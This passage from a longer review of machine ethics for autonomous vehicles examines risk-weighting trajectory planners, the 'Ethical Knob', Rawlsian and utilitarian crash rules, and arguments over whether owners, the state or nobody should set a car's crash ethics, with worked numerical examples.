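Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that makes the division explicit. For each possible path, it calculates every road user's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate uses speed, mass, angle and point of impact, and whether the person has a vehicle around them. It ignores age and gender. The planner accepts a path above a maximum risk only if it has no better option, so it may stay behind a cyclist instead of overtaking. It then scores the remaining paths on comfort, progress and a risk cost:

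risk cost = (A × average risk) + (E × inequality) + (M × worst harm) − (A × responsibility)

A, E and M are weights. Inequality is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. The worst-harm term is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, so it adds a form of risk aversion to a formula for dividing risk. The responsibility term makes the planner count risk less when it falls on people who create the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules.

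A simplified example with one passenger and one cyclist shows how the weights matter. In it, the worst harm is the same on every path, nobody is responsible for the danger, and the risks are in arbitrary units.

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Inequality | Risk cost with A = E = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Close to the lorry | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
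| Close to both | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

A planner that minimises only the average risk, or only the passenger's, drives close to the cyclist. With equal weights, it moves towards the lorry. But equal weights also rank the third path above the first, although the third path is worse for the passenger and no better for the cyclist. This can happen whenever E is more than half of A, because raising the safest person's risk then gives a path a better score even if nobody gains. A smaller inequality weight avoids the problem. With A = 1 and E = 0.3, the path near the lorry still ranks first, and the third path ranks last.

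Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They compared it with a selfish version, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard version, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the equal-weight version kept the car's own risk about as low as the selfish version did, with lower risks to third parties, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Harm in the simulated accidents broadly followed the same pattern, but the advantage for pedestrians and cyclists was less clear. The researchers attributed this partly to the small number of accidents. The other road users did not react to the car, and the test left out the responsibility term.

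An owner could set these weights as easily as those for comfort or speed. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses similar terms for average risk, inequality and worst harm in its "ethical" mode, and has a "selfish" mode that counts only the risk to the car itself. Geisslinger and colleagues call user choice important, but they also want the weights to come from a consensus among all road users. A system could reconcile these aims by letting owners move the weights only toward protecting third parties, as many of the German participants did with the slider. This shift would still need a limit, because the owner's passengers would share the extra risk.

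## Setting conduct in an unavoidable crash

In ordinary traffic, a planner can shift risk between a passenger and a cyclist while keeping it low for both, but in an unavoidable crash every manoeuvre is likely to kill or injure somebody. An ethics setting determines which manoeuvre the car makes. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) proposed a dial that would let the passenger choose this setting before the trip.

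### Three modes

The simplest version of the knob has three positions. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save people outside. In egoistic mode, it always saves its passengers. In impartial mode, every life counts equally and the car minimises deaths. If each option would kill the same number of people, it follows a preset default or chooses at random.

Suppose the car can either stay on course and kill one pedestrian, or swerve and kill its only passenger. The egoistic car stays on course, the altruistic car swerves, and the impartial car uses its default setting. If there are several pedestrians, the impartial car swerves too.

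The knob has no effect when no passenger is at risk. If the car can either kill several pedestrians by staying on course or kill one passer-by by swerving, it swerves in every mode, because that minimises deaths. A human driver might refuse to swerve, believing that killing someone is worse than letting others die. Contissa and colleagues reject this reasoning for a self-driving car because somebody decides its behaviour in advance, so staying on course is as deliberate as swerving. An owner who sees a moral difference between killing and letting die therefore can't express it with the knob.

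### A weight on the passenger's life

The three modes assume that the car knows who will die. In practice it can only estimate probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous knob. Its position, x, is the weight on the passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight on a third party's life. The car compares two costs and chooses the lower:

cost of swerving = x × probability that the passenger dies

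cost of going straight = (1 − x) × probability that the third party dies

In their example, x is 0.6, so the passenger's life counts one and a half times as much as the third party's. Swerving has a 0.5 probability of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 0.9 probability of killing the third party. The weighted risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves. If the third party's probability of death is 0.7 instead, the weighted risk of going straight is only 0.28 and the car goes straight. With equal weights it would still swerve, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 is less than 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

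When several people share the same risk, the car multiplies the cost by the number of people. With four passengers and two third parties, the original probabilities give a cost of 1.2 for swerving and 0.72 for going straight, so the car goes straight.

The knob has no effect when only third parties are at risk. Both costs in the formula then contain the same factor, 1 − x, so changing x can't alter which is lower. At x = 1 both costs are zero, and the car needs a separate rule to choose between them.

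A setting that strongly favors the passenger can make the car kill a third party to avoid a small risk to the passenger. Contissa and colleagues imagine a passenger who values their own life 99 times as much as a third party's. Going straight would certainly kill the third party, while swerving has a 2% chance of killing the passenger and would otherwise kill nobody. With weights of 0.99 for the passenger and 0.01 for the third party, the weighted risk is 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198 for swerving and 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for going straight, so the car goes straight and kills the third party.

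The table shows how much risk the passenger would have to face before the car hit a third party who was certain to die.

| Knob position (x) | Value of the passenger's life relative to a third party's | Risk to the passenger above which the car goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | None |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1% |

Equal turns of the knob therefore have very unequal effects. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the relative value of the passenger's life by half, while moving it from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that value by 11. An owner would understand the choice better if the knob displayed the risk in the last column instead of x. Contissa and colleagues want the law to limit how selfish a setting can be, as a kind of safety floor.

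They also expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings. In later slides, Contissa and colleagues describe a preliminary simulation in which 1,000 cars adjusted their knobs with experience over 1,000 rounds. The population quickly became egoistic when the cost of individual choices, such as a premium or a fine, was low, and became altruistic when it was high. Because the simulated cars were designed to respond to payoffs, the results show how incentives could work but not how large a premium would need to be to change real owners' choices.

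In *A genetic approach to the ethical knob*, Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues (2020) had software set the knob instead. They evolved neural networks that learned from simulated collisions to balance the passengers' ethical preferences against social values, so the setting would no longer reflect only what the owner wants.

### Fewest deaths or the best worst case

The knob weights passengers against third parties, but the car also needs a rule for combining the risks to several people. A utilitarian rule adds them up and minimises the expected number of deaths. The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed an alternative based on John Rawls's argument that fair rules are those people would choose without knowing their own position in society. Rawls thought people choosing this way would make the worst position as good as possible. Under Leben's rule, the car takes the manoeuvre that gives the worst-off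 person the best chance of survival.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through a case with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car brakes and stays on course, each pedestrian has a 0.05 probability of surviving. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 0.01 probability. Anyone the manoeuvre doesn't endanger has a 0.99 probability. The software chooses the manoeuvre with the higher minimum probability of survival, so the car stays on course (0.05 against 0.01). This leads to about 3.8 expected deaths, compared with about 1.0 for swerving.

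The result depends on a difference of four percentage points. If the passenger had the 0.05 chance and the pedestrians the 0.01, the car would swerve. No car could estimate the chances of survival that precisely moments before a crash, so small errors would often determine who died.

Ties cause another problem. If each of the five people would have a 0.05 chance of survival when endangered, the worst cases for swerving and staying on course are equal. Philosophical Disquisitions describes the software as then removing every 0.05 and comparing the remaining values. These are all 0.99, so the software chooses at random between swerving, which endangers one person, and staying on course, which endangers four. Removing only one 0.05 from each side would avoid this, since the next-worst probability would be 0.05 for staying on course and 0.99 for swerving.

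Contissa and colleagues use the reasoning behind the Rawlsian rule to object to it. In their example, going straight has a 0.9 probability of killing one pedestrian, and swerving has a 0.6 probability of killing each of three passers-by. The utilitarian car goes straight, since 0.9 expected deaths is fewer than 1.8. The Rawlsian car swerves, because the worst-off person then faces a 0.6 risk of death instead of 0.9. But somebody who didn't know which of the four people they would be has a 0.225 chance of dying if the car goes straight and a 0.45 chance if it swerves. That person seems to have good reason to prefer the utilitarian rule.

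Contissa and colleagues find the Rawlsian rule more plausible when injuries differ in severity. Suppose one person would certainly lose the use of both legs if the car went straight, and three people would certainly lose the use of one leg each if it swerved. If losing the use of both legs is twice as bad as losing the use of one, swerving does more harm in total, but nobody suffers the worst injury. They consider swerving defensible on grounds of equality, though "very debatable". They argue that in the earlier example the difference in risk is a poor guide to who is worst off, because somebody who dies after a 0.9 risk is hardly worse off than somebody who dies after a 0.6 risk.

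### A menu of six theories

In *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles*, Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020) propose letting the owner choose one of six ethical theories on the car's screen, which the car then stores. In danger, the car first looks for a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, and it applies the chosen theory only if there is none.

Each setting ranks the same eight concerns. The settings differ mainly in how they rank four of them: harming as few people as possible, limiting the worst injury to any one person, protecting passengers, and protecting people outside the car. The other four are about occupied vehicles, children or incapacitated people in the car, animals, and objects.

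| Setting | Highest priority | Next | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Harm the fewest people | Limit the worst injury | Protect passengers and people outside equally |
| Distributive justice | Limit the worst injury | Harm the fewest people | Protect passengers and people outside equally |
| Deontological | Protect people outside, and any children or incapacitated people in the car | Harm the fewest people | Limit the worst injury |
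| Kantian | Protect people outside | Harm the fewest people | Protect passengers |
| Altruistic | Protect people outside | Protect passengers | Harm the fewest people |
| Egoistic | Protect passengers | Protect people outside | Harm the fewest people |

The Rawlsian setting is based on distributive justice. The deontological setting, which is based on duties, gives special protection to children in the car because, unlike healthy adults, they haven't knowingly accepted the risk of riding in it.

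The law would limit every setting, and the limits could vary by country. Millan Blanquel and colleagues assume that a car may not sacrifice two or more lives to save one, so the egoistic setting applies only when there are as many people outside as inside. This makes it much weaker than the knob's egoistic mode, which would save one passenger even if several pedestrians died as a result. The same limit would presumably stop an altruistic car from sacrificing four passengers for one pedestrian.

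The proposal leaves unclear how the ranking of concerns determines the car's manoeuvre. The car applies the manoeuvre that complies with the most constraints, which can conflict with the ranking. Suppose an altruistic car must either hit a pedestrian or hit a wall and injure its passenger just as badly. Under the ranking, it would hit the wall, because people outside come first. But hitting the wall harms both a passenger and an object, while hitting the pedestrian violates only the concern for people outside, so a car that counts constraints would hit the pedestrian. The concerns also include no probabilities, so the software would need another rule to decide whether a 2% risk of injury counts as harming a passenger. Simulation would have exposed such gaps, but Millan Blanquel and colleagues left it to future work.

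### Learning from two people's judgements

An owner who has never heard of deontology could instead judge sample crashes and let software learn from the answers. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such a method with two raters from a college population, neither of whom had formally studied utilitarian or Kantian ethics.

The researchers used 200 scenarios in which braking could not prevent a collision, 160 for training and 40 for testing. They described each scenario to the software with 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians were in each direction. The car could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Raters compared pairs of manoeuvres and chose the one they considered more ethical. From these choices, a reward model learned to score actions, using the same Bradley–Terry formula that can estimate a buyer's preferences between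 drives. The researchers then trained a driving policy on a reward that combined these scores (weighted 0.7) with fixed safety rules (weighted 0.3).

The policy's choices matched a rule that minimises pedestrian casualties in 42.5% of the test scenarios, or 17 of 40. When the researchers trained the policy on a reward they had designed instead of the raters' judgements, agreement peaked at 90.3%. That figure can't be a score on 40 scenarios, where the nearest possible values are 90% and 92.5%, so the two results may not be directly comparable. Even so, 42.5% is very low. Swerving left was the correct answer in half of the 200 scenarios, so a car that always swerved left would have agreed with the rule more often.

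Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the policy learned this preference. They report a drift towards self-sacrifice in about half the scenarios, and link it to people's tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful inaction.

Their results also support a simpler explanation, which is that the reward model learned accidental features of the raters' answers. In a caption, the researchers describe it as overfitting to "human preference noise". That would explain why the policy never used one of its three actions, swerving left, in any of the 200 scenarios, though it did swerve right. Raters who admired self-sacrifice or disliked swerving would have had no obvious reason to object to only one direction. The rule also counts only pedestrians, so a car that sacrificed its passengers to spare pedestrians should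 usually have complied with it.

Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two raters are too few to show what people in general want. That isn't a flaw in itself for a personal ethics setting, because the aim is to copy one person. The experiment shows that a couple of people's answers can greatly change what a car does in a crash. But the researchers trained one model on both raters and tested it against a rule that neither had chosen, so the experiment can't show that the car did what either of them wanted.

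A proper test would be to train a separate model for each person and use it to predict that person's answers to new dilemmas. Kim and colleagues made such predictions for the Moral Machine's respondents. Repeating some dilemmas would show how consistently each person answers, which limits how accurate any model of them could be. Until a system passes such a test, an owner can't tell whether an odd choice reflects their own morals or a training error.

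### What the car can see and do

Many critics think such dilemmas are the wrong thing to program for. They argue that real dilemmas are extremely rare, and that a car in one would know too little to apply its setting. The dilemmas derive from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless somebody diverts it towards one. According to Brookings' *The folly of trolleys*, this framing distracts from how self-driving cars work and from the real ethical problems they raise.

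Hölzer (2025) points out in *Enter Technico* that current systems can't reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, and can't always count the people in front of them. Small people, such as children, are also harder for sensors to detect, so a car may treat them worse even if its ethics setting favours them. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the article as a doctoral candidate in Hamburg.

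This is a strong objection to settings that weigh the young against the old. It affects the Ethical Knob less, since the knob only distinguishes people inside the car from people outside, but the knob still requires probabilities of death. In the example where the passenger's risk is 0.5, a position of 0.6 makes the car swerve when the third party's risk is above 0.75, while equal weights make it swerve above 0.5. The choice between these settings therefore matters only if the car estimates the third party's risk at between 0.5 and 0.75. If that estimate could easily be wrong by 0.2, the error may matter more than the setting.

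Hölzer also argues that swerving creates risks the car can't predict. Other road users, including some it hasn't detected, may react unexpectedly. If it leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. He notes that the United Nations regulation for Level 3 lane-keeping systems allows an evasive manoeuvre only under three conditions:

1. It is at least as safe as braking for the people in the car and other road users.
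2. It doesn't cause a collision with another road user in the car's predicted path.
3. It doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably.

Under these conditions, a car would have to brake and stay on course in all three crashes that Contissa and colleagues use to explain the knob, because swerving would kill either the passenger or a passer-by. Hölzer concludes that braking should be the default in every crash, which resembles having no ethics setting.

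*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) supports this default with physics. A tyre has limited grip, and braking and turning both use it. A car that swerves as hard as it can must therefore brake less, or it will skid. In a true dilemma, the obstacle is within the car's stopping distance, so any swerve that avoids it has to be sharp.

In a simplified example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h, a pedestrian is 10 metres ahead, and the tyres can provide 8 metres per second squared of acceleration in total. If the car uses all of it to brake, it hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. If it uses 6 to turn, only about 5.3 remain for braking, because the two combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. By the time the car draws level with the pedestrian, it has moved about 2 metres sideways and will hit anyone there at about 34 km/h.

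That difference in speed matters because, according to research that Davnall cites, a pedestrian's risk of death in a collision at 50 km/h is more than twice as high as at 40 and more than five times as high as at 30. If a death were three times as likely at 34 km/h as at 21, swerving towards one person would cause as many expected deaths as braking towards three. A skid can also turn the car sideways, which endangers its passengers. Davnall quotes a driver's risk of death at an impact speed of 30 miles an hour as 3% in a frontal collision and 25% in a collision on the driver's side.

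Davnall claims that braking in a straight line is always the least risky choice, given what the car can know. Physics alone doesn't support so strong a claim, because swerving towards one person, even at a higher impact speed, could do less harm than braking towards a large enough crowd. She answers that the car couldn't reliably count the crowd or predict which way people would jump, but better sensors would weaken this answer. Her argument covers only single-vehicle crashes in which the brakes work, so it doesn't settle the Moral Machine's brake-failure cases, although she thinks a well-maintained car would almost never face one.

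Another reason for caution, Hölzer argues, is that people may not want to make the distinctions that dilemmas force on them. He discusses a study by Bigman and Gray in which the share of participants who preferred to save people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7% when they could ask the car to treat both sides equally. By Hölzer's reading of the supplementary data, 81.6% chose equal treatment even when one group was larger, and only 17.9% wanted to save more lives. A book he reviews gives these two figures the other way round. Even with the equal-treatment option, 53.1% still wanted to spare people who had obeyed the law. Any menu of ethics settings should therefore let owners decline to favour anyone, or it will record preferences they expressed only because they had to choose.

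### The same choice on every trip

Rarity alone is a weak reason to ignore a dilemma. If one car in 100,000 faced one each year, a fleet of ten million would face 100 a year. The stronger reply to the critics is that a car weighs some people's safety against others' long before a crash is unavoidable. Krügel and Uhl argue that self-driving cars distribute risk in regular traffic whether or not their designers intend it, so designers can't avoid the ethical question with a rule such as "hitting the brakes". A car that braked for every small probability of a collision would never get anywhere.

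*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* shows how a choice very like the knob's can affect ordinary driving. Its planner estimates risk separately for the car and for other road users. The two estimates can differ, for instance because a cyclist would suffer more in the collision or because another driver can't predict what the car will do. An egoistic setting minimises only the risk to the car, an altruistic one only the risk to others, and a collective one the average of the two. These settings correspond to knob positions of 1, 0 and 0.5.

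The researchers simulated 683 scenarios at junctions, at merges and on a motorway. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one increased the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. In one left turn at a T-junction, the egoistic car turned ahead of the approaching traffic, while the collective and altruistic cars stopped to let another vehicle pass. The altruistic setting produced the most risk overall because the car took on so much risk itself.

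These percentages measure the planner's own estimates of risk, not injuries. The other vehicles didn't react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how well other road users could predict its movements. But the experiment shows that the weight given to other people's safety can change what a car does at a junction, where an owner would see the effect every day. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* similarly calls for cars to anticipate ethical problems in everyday traffic, before they become emergencies.

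This reply makes a good case for letting ethics into the planner's everyday weights, but that doesn't establish that the same weights should decide an unavoidable crash. With the knob at 0.5, the car would wait a few seconds longer at a junction, but it would also drive its passenger into a wall whenever the passenger had a slightly better chance of survival than the pedestrian. An owner could reasonably want the first behavior and refuse the second. A designer could respect both wishes by having the car use the owner's weight in normal traffic and brake in a straight line once a collision is unavoidable. The drawback is that the car would do this even in the rare crash where it could clearly detect that swerving would save several people.

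## Whether the owner, the state or nobody should choose

If a car may swerve to protect somebody once a crash is unavoidable, a person or an institution must first decide whom it should protect. Nobody would have to pick such an ethics setting if every car braked in a straight line instead. The philosopher Jason Millar wants owners to decide, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller want the state to, and Bracanović wants cars that never choose between lives.

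### The tunnel problem

Millar makes his case with the tunnel problem in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). You are riding in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road. Just before a narrow tunnel, a child tries to run across the road and trips in the middle of the lane. The car can either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the entrance and kill you.

Millar argues that the tunnel problem has no right answer that a designer could apply to every car. He compares it with end-of-life decisions in medicine. Patients with cancer decide whether to have chemotherapy, and dying patients decide whether doctors should try to restart their hearts. A doctor who treats patients without their consent acts paternalistically, because the doctor's judgement replaces theirs on a deeply personal question. In Millar's view, a designer who fixes the outcome of the tunnel problem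 does the same to the owner. Owners might well choose differently. Millar imagines a very old driver who would always sacrifice herself for a child, and an animal lover who would steer into the wall to spare a deer.

Millar doesn't want cars to ask their owners about everything. Doctors need explicit consent only for sufficiently serious decisions, and he wants designers to apply a similar test. He also excludes some settings, such as one that swerves only to avoid males. The philosopher Roger Crisp notes this exclusion in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* and finds it hard to reconcile with the idea that the dilemma has no right answer. Crisp suggests that there is a right answer within the range of reasonable views, and that individuals may choose within that range because nobody knows which view is correct.

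But uncertainty can also favour a single setting. Crisp points out that some people would condemn a driver who hits the child, while few would condemn one who turns into the wall. A driver who wants to minimise the chance of doing wrong should therefore turn, and a designer should program the car to turn for the same reason. One reader replied that people admire a driver who gives up her own life, but few would approve of forcing her to. Crisp also notes that if cars always swerved, somebody could deliberately step in front of one to make it crash. If cars couldn't recognise such people, he thinks perhaps every car should keep going.

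### Whose life the owner may risk

A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only their own life, but in the tunnel problem the child's life also depends on the owner's choice. Another reader of the Oxford Uehiro Centre article proposes a closer comparison, in which two patients need the same organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it. The reader concludes that the owner had no right to decide alone. If so, this also answers the charge of paternalism, which, as Thoma notes, applies only if the choice was the owner's to make.

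The medical comparison supports letting some owners choose. A patient may refuse an organ but may not claim one at another patient's expense. Similarly, the old driver travelling alone may give up her car's protection to save a child, and a designer who prevented this would be acting paternalistically. An owner who wants the car to kill the child needs a different justification. Crisp mentions the argument that the driver isn't responsible for the child being in the road and has a right not to sacrifice herself. But this appeals to self-defence rather than consent, and the state could recognise such a right in a rule for all cars. An owner who chooses to save the child can still give up only her own protection, not that of a grandchild in the back seat who hasn't agreed to it.

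The reader who proposed the organ comparison also describes a more ordinary conflict. Suppose manufacturers found that driving at 80% of the speed limit would prevent almost all collisions with pedestrians and cyclists but make journeys take 25% longer. The reader expects most owners to override a lower speed cap if they can, because drivers already take such risks to save time. The owner would save time, but people outside the car would bear most of the added risk. The owner's claim to decide is weaker here than in the tunnel problem because the owner's life isn't at stake.

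### Responsibility for the outcome

Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja (2020), in *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap*, defend the owner's choice on other grounds. They first argue from resilience, a system's ability to preserve what people value most when something goes wrong. Engineers can't prevent every crash, so society must also decide what to protect when one happens. The three authors count people's autonomy among the things worth protecting, and argue that letting owners choose the setting preserves it even in a crash with no good outcome, whichever setting they choose.

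Soltanzadeh and colleagues' argument shows that the owner's autonomy matters, but not that it matters more than a pedestrian's life. They want regulators to ban settings that discriminate by race or gender, because they think the duty to protect others from harm outweighs the duty to respect the owner's autonomy in such cases. A setting that kills three pedestrians to save one passenger also severely harms others. Self-preservation is a more respectable motive than racism, but they would still need to explain why it entitles an owner to impose that harm.

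Their other argument concerns the responsibility gap, which arises when people could have controlled a serious outcome but nobody bears responsibility for it. They imagine a society that reasonably decides not to require lightning rods because storms are rare and rods are expensive. Lightning then kills people whom a rod would have saved, but neither the builder nor the people who made the rule did anything wrong. Self-driving cars could create similar gaps if nobody required manufacturers to consider whom their cars might harm. With adjustable settings, the manufacturer would be responsible for providing them and the owner for the choice.

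A mandatory setting would also close the gap, because the legislators who chose it would be responsible for it. The argument therefore supports making a deliberate choice, but it doesn't show that the owner should make it.

### A prisoner's dilemma between owners

Gogoll and Müller argue that everyone would be less safe if owners could choose. They think personal ethics settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table illustrates this with invented figures for an owner's yearly risk of death, in deaths per million riders.

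| The owner's setting | Everyone else minimises harm | Everyone else is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-minimising | 2 | 4 |
| Selfish | 1 | 3 |

If everyone starts with the harm-minimising setting, an owner who switches to the selfish one cuts their risk from 2 to 1, because their car always protects them while other cars still sometimes sacrifice their own passengers. If everyone else is selfish, switching cuts the owner's risk from 4 to 3. Because switching lowers an owner's risk in both cases, every owner switches and faces a risk of 3, whereas they would have faced a risk of 2 if nobody had switched.

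Bracanović reports that Gogoll and Müller expect even generous owners to switch to a selfish setting once they realise that selfish owners are taking advantage of them. Gogoll and Müller propose a law requiring every car to minimise harm to everyone affected. They think the easiest way to introduce it is through an industry standard that binds manufacturers, so that owners have no setting to change.

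Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises an example in which two people are in one car, one person is in another, and only one car's occupants can survive. A mandatory harm-minimising rule sacrifices the person travelling alone, so one person dies. If both cars are selfish and each car's occupants are equally likely to die, 1.5 people die on average. Someone equally likely to be any of the three therefore has a one-in-three chance of dying under the mandatory rule and a one-in-two chance if the cars are selfish.

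The argument depends on three assumptions:

1. Most owners would choose selfish settings.
2. Everyone faces similar risks.
3. Dilemmas cause enough deaths to matter.

### Would owners choose selfishly?

The best-known evidence comes from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Science* in 2016. They ran six online surveys of Americans, who earned 25 cents each. The table gives one result from each survey. Scores run up to 100.

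| What participants judged | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether sacrificing one passenger is more moral than killing ten pedestrians | 182 | 76% said it was |
| Whether a car should sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian | 451 | 23% approved |
| How likely they were to buy a car, imagining a relative riding with them | 259 | Median of 19 for a harm-minimising car and 50 for a protective one |
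| How to divide 100 points between types of car, including one that sacrifices its passenger to save ten people | 267 | That car got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's use and 33 for their own purchase |
| Whether the law should enforce a car's sacrifice of its passenger to save ten pedestrians | 376 | Average agreement between 33 and 46 (95% confidence interval) |
| How likely they were to buy a car with and without such regulation | 393 | Median of 21 with regulation and 59 without |

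These answers fit the prisoner's dilemma well, because people approved of the harm-minimising car but were less keen to buy one. In a poll that Bracanović cites, 64% of respondents said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves. However, all these people were answering questions about certain death in an imaginary crash. A buyer comparing real cars would also consider the price and the small chance of such a crash.

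Other studies support the moral approval. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had people drive in virtual reality towards groups of human figures of different sizes and ages. Participants generally spared as many as possible, and the other variables had limited influence. The reluctance to buy also has some support. Kassens-Noor, Siegel and Decaminada (2021), in *Choosing Ethics Over Morals*, cite 2018 research in which people would not buy a car that would sacrifice them for others.

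The dilemma may be weaker when the danger is a small risk instead of certain death. In the German survey by Krügel and Uhl, people accepted some extra risk to themselves to protect others. That survey is from 2021 and the other studies are older, so none of them can show whether attitudes have changed as driverless cars have become more familiar. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap in purchase intentions might not last.

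A surcharge might persuade even selfish owners to keep the harm-minimising setting, without a ban on the selfish one. In the invented figures, the selfish setting reduces an owner's yearly risk of dying by one in a million. An owner who values their own life at $10 million would pay up to $10 a year for that reduction, so a yearly surcharge of $11 would be enough to deter them. The higher insurance premiums that Contissa and colleagues expect for selfish settings could work this way, but rich owners could pay the surcharge and keep the advantage.

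### Unequal risks and put-off buyers

The three-person example depends on everyone being equally likely to sit in either car. Somebody who always travels alone would be certain to die in that crash under the harm-minimising rule, but would have an even chance of surviving if both cars were selfish. For somebody who always shares a car, the rule would reduce the chance of dying from even to zero. The rule still saves lives overall, but commuters who drive alone could reasonably deny that it serves their interests.

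Pedestrians don't fit the model either, because a selfish car can put them at risk and they have no setting to switch in response. That strengthens the case for a law, but the reason is fairness to third parties rather than a bargain that benefits every owner.

If dilemmas are as rare as critics such as Hölzer and Davnall suggest, the incentive to be selfish remains, but a law would save few lives. It could even increase deaths, as Bonnefon and colleagues point out, if it discouraged people from buying a safer kind of car. They cite an estimate that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90% of accidents. If deaths fell by 90% too, and selfish self-driving cars caused 3 deaths per million riders, ordinary cars would cause 30. The law would reduce the risk from 3 to 2 for people who still bought a self-driving car, but anyone it put off would face a risk of 30. It would cause more deaths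 than it prevented if it put off more than about one rider in 28. In the sixth survey, regulation cut the median likelihood of buying by almost two-thirds. Real buyers would probably react less strongly, but even a small drop in sales could make the law do more harm than good.

### Which rule the state would impose

Legislators would also have to agree on a setting. Hölzer discusses a method from a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair. They favour policies that fit both public preferences and established moral theories, and use human rights to break ties. Age is one of their examples. Sparing the young was the third-strongest preference in the Moral Machine, but 61.1% of participants in Bigman and Gray's study preferred to treat all ages equally when they had that option. Kantian ethics forbids distinctions based on age, while a utilitarian might favour young people because they have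 more years to live. Since both public preferences and moral theories are divided, the human right to equality breaks the tie in favour of ignoring age.

Hölzer objects that human rights can exclude unacceptable rules but may still leave several acceptable ones. Bracanović objects more fundamentally that a majority vote can't make a rule morally right. A vote can't make a speed limit morally right either, but the limit still binds drivers who voted against it. However, a mandatory ethics setting, unlike a speed limit, can determine which of two people dies, so legislators may need a stronger justification for it than winning a vote.

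### The case for no ethics setting

Bracanović argues that personal and mandatory settings both violate deontological principles, which concern duties, and utilitarian ones, which concern everyone's wellbeing.

Bracanović's deontological argument relies on Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. If you order a pizza, you use the delivery driver as a means to get it, but the driver has agreed to this. A pedestrian hasn't agreed to die so that the owner of a selfish car can live. He thinks that with a mandatory setting, the state treats the victims in the same way. The setting also takes a life-or-death moral decision away from the individual.

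Bracanović also has utilitarian objections. Selfish settings give the owner's life more weight than other people's and would probably increase the number of deaths. He accepts that a mandatory setting would save the most lives of the three options, but argues that it would also frighten people. He compares it to a surgeon killing a healthy patient and using the organs to save five others, and to a "survival lottery" in which a computer picks people at random to be killed for their organs. Most utilitarians reject such schemes because everyone would live in fear of being next. A mandatory setting would similarly kill people because of bad luck, such as crossing the road when other people outnumber them.

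He concludes that a car without an ethics setting is the best compromise. It would save fewer lives than a mandatory setting but more than selfish settings, without deliberately choosing one life over another.

The comparison with organ donation is imperfect because the healthy patient was in no danger until the surgeon intervened, whereas all road users are already at risk from cars. A harm-minimising rule would reduce that risk for most of them. The comparison fits better if a car swerves onto the pavement and kills somebody who was safe there. Bracanović says he isn't trying to answer the empirical question of whether people would be frightened. People already accept some risk of a random death in traffic without living in terror, but he replies that one could defend the survival lottery in the same way and people would still dread it.

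The charge of using people as a means also applies to fewer crashes than he suggests. Hölzer recounts a case devised by Paulo and Kirchmair in which an empty self-driving car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians. The only way to stop it is to direct a small car with one passenger into its path. This uses the passenger as a means, because the rescue works only if his car is there to block the other one. In an ordinary swerve, the rescue would work just as well if the victim were somewhere else. The swerve may still be wrong, but Kant's principle doesn't obviously explain why.

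Bracanović also makes his own proposal look more harmful than it is. He quotes a hypothetical case from 2019 in which two companies' cars both eliminate 80% of traffic deaths, so 20 remain of every 100. With one company's cars, 10 passengers and 10 pedestrians die. The other company's cars favour passengers, so 2 passengers and 18 pedestrians die. Buyers prefer the second company, and the risk to pedestrians rises. Bracanović then assumes that ethics settings could eliminate the remaining 20% of deaths, and argues that even this would not justify them. But an ethics setting operates only when somebody will be hurt whatever the car does. It can change who dies and sometimes reduce the number, but it can't prevent every death, so giving it up would lose fewer lives than he assumes.

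### Where the harm falls without a setting

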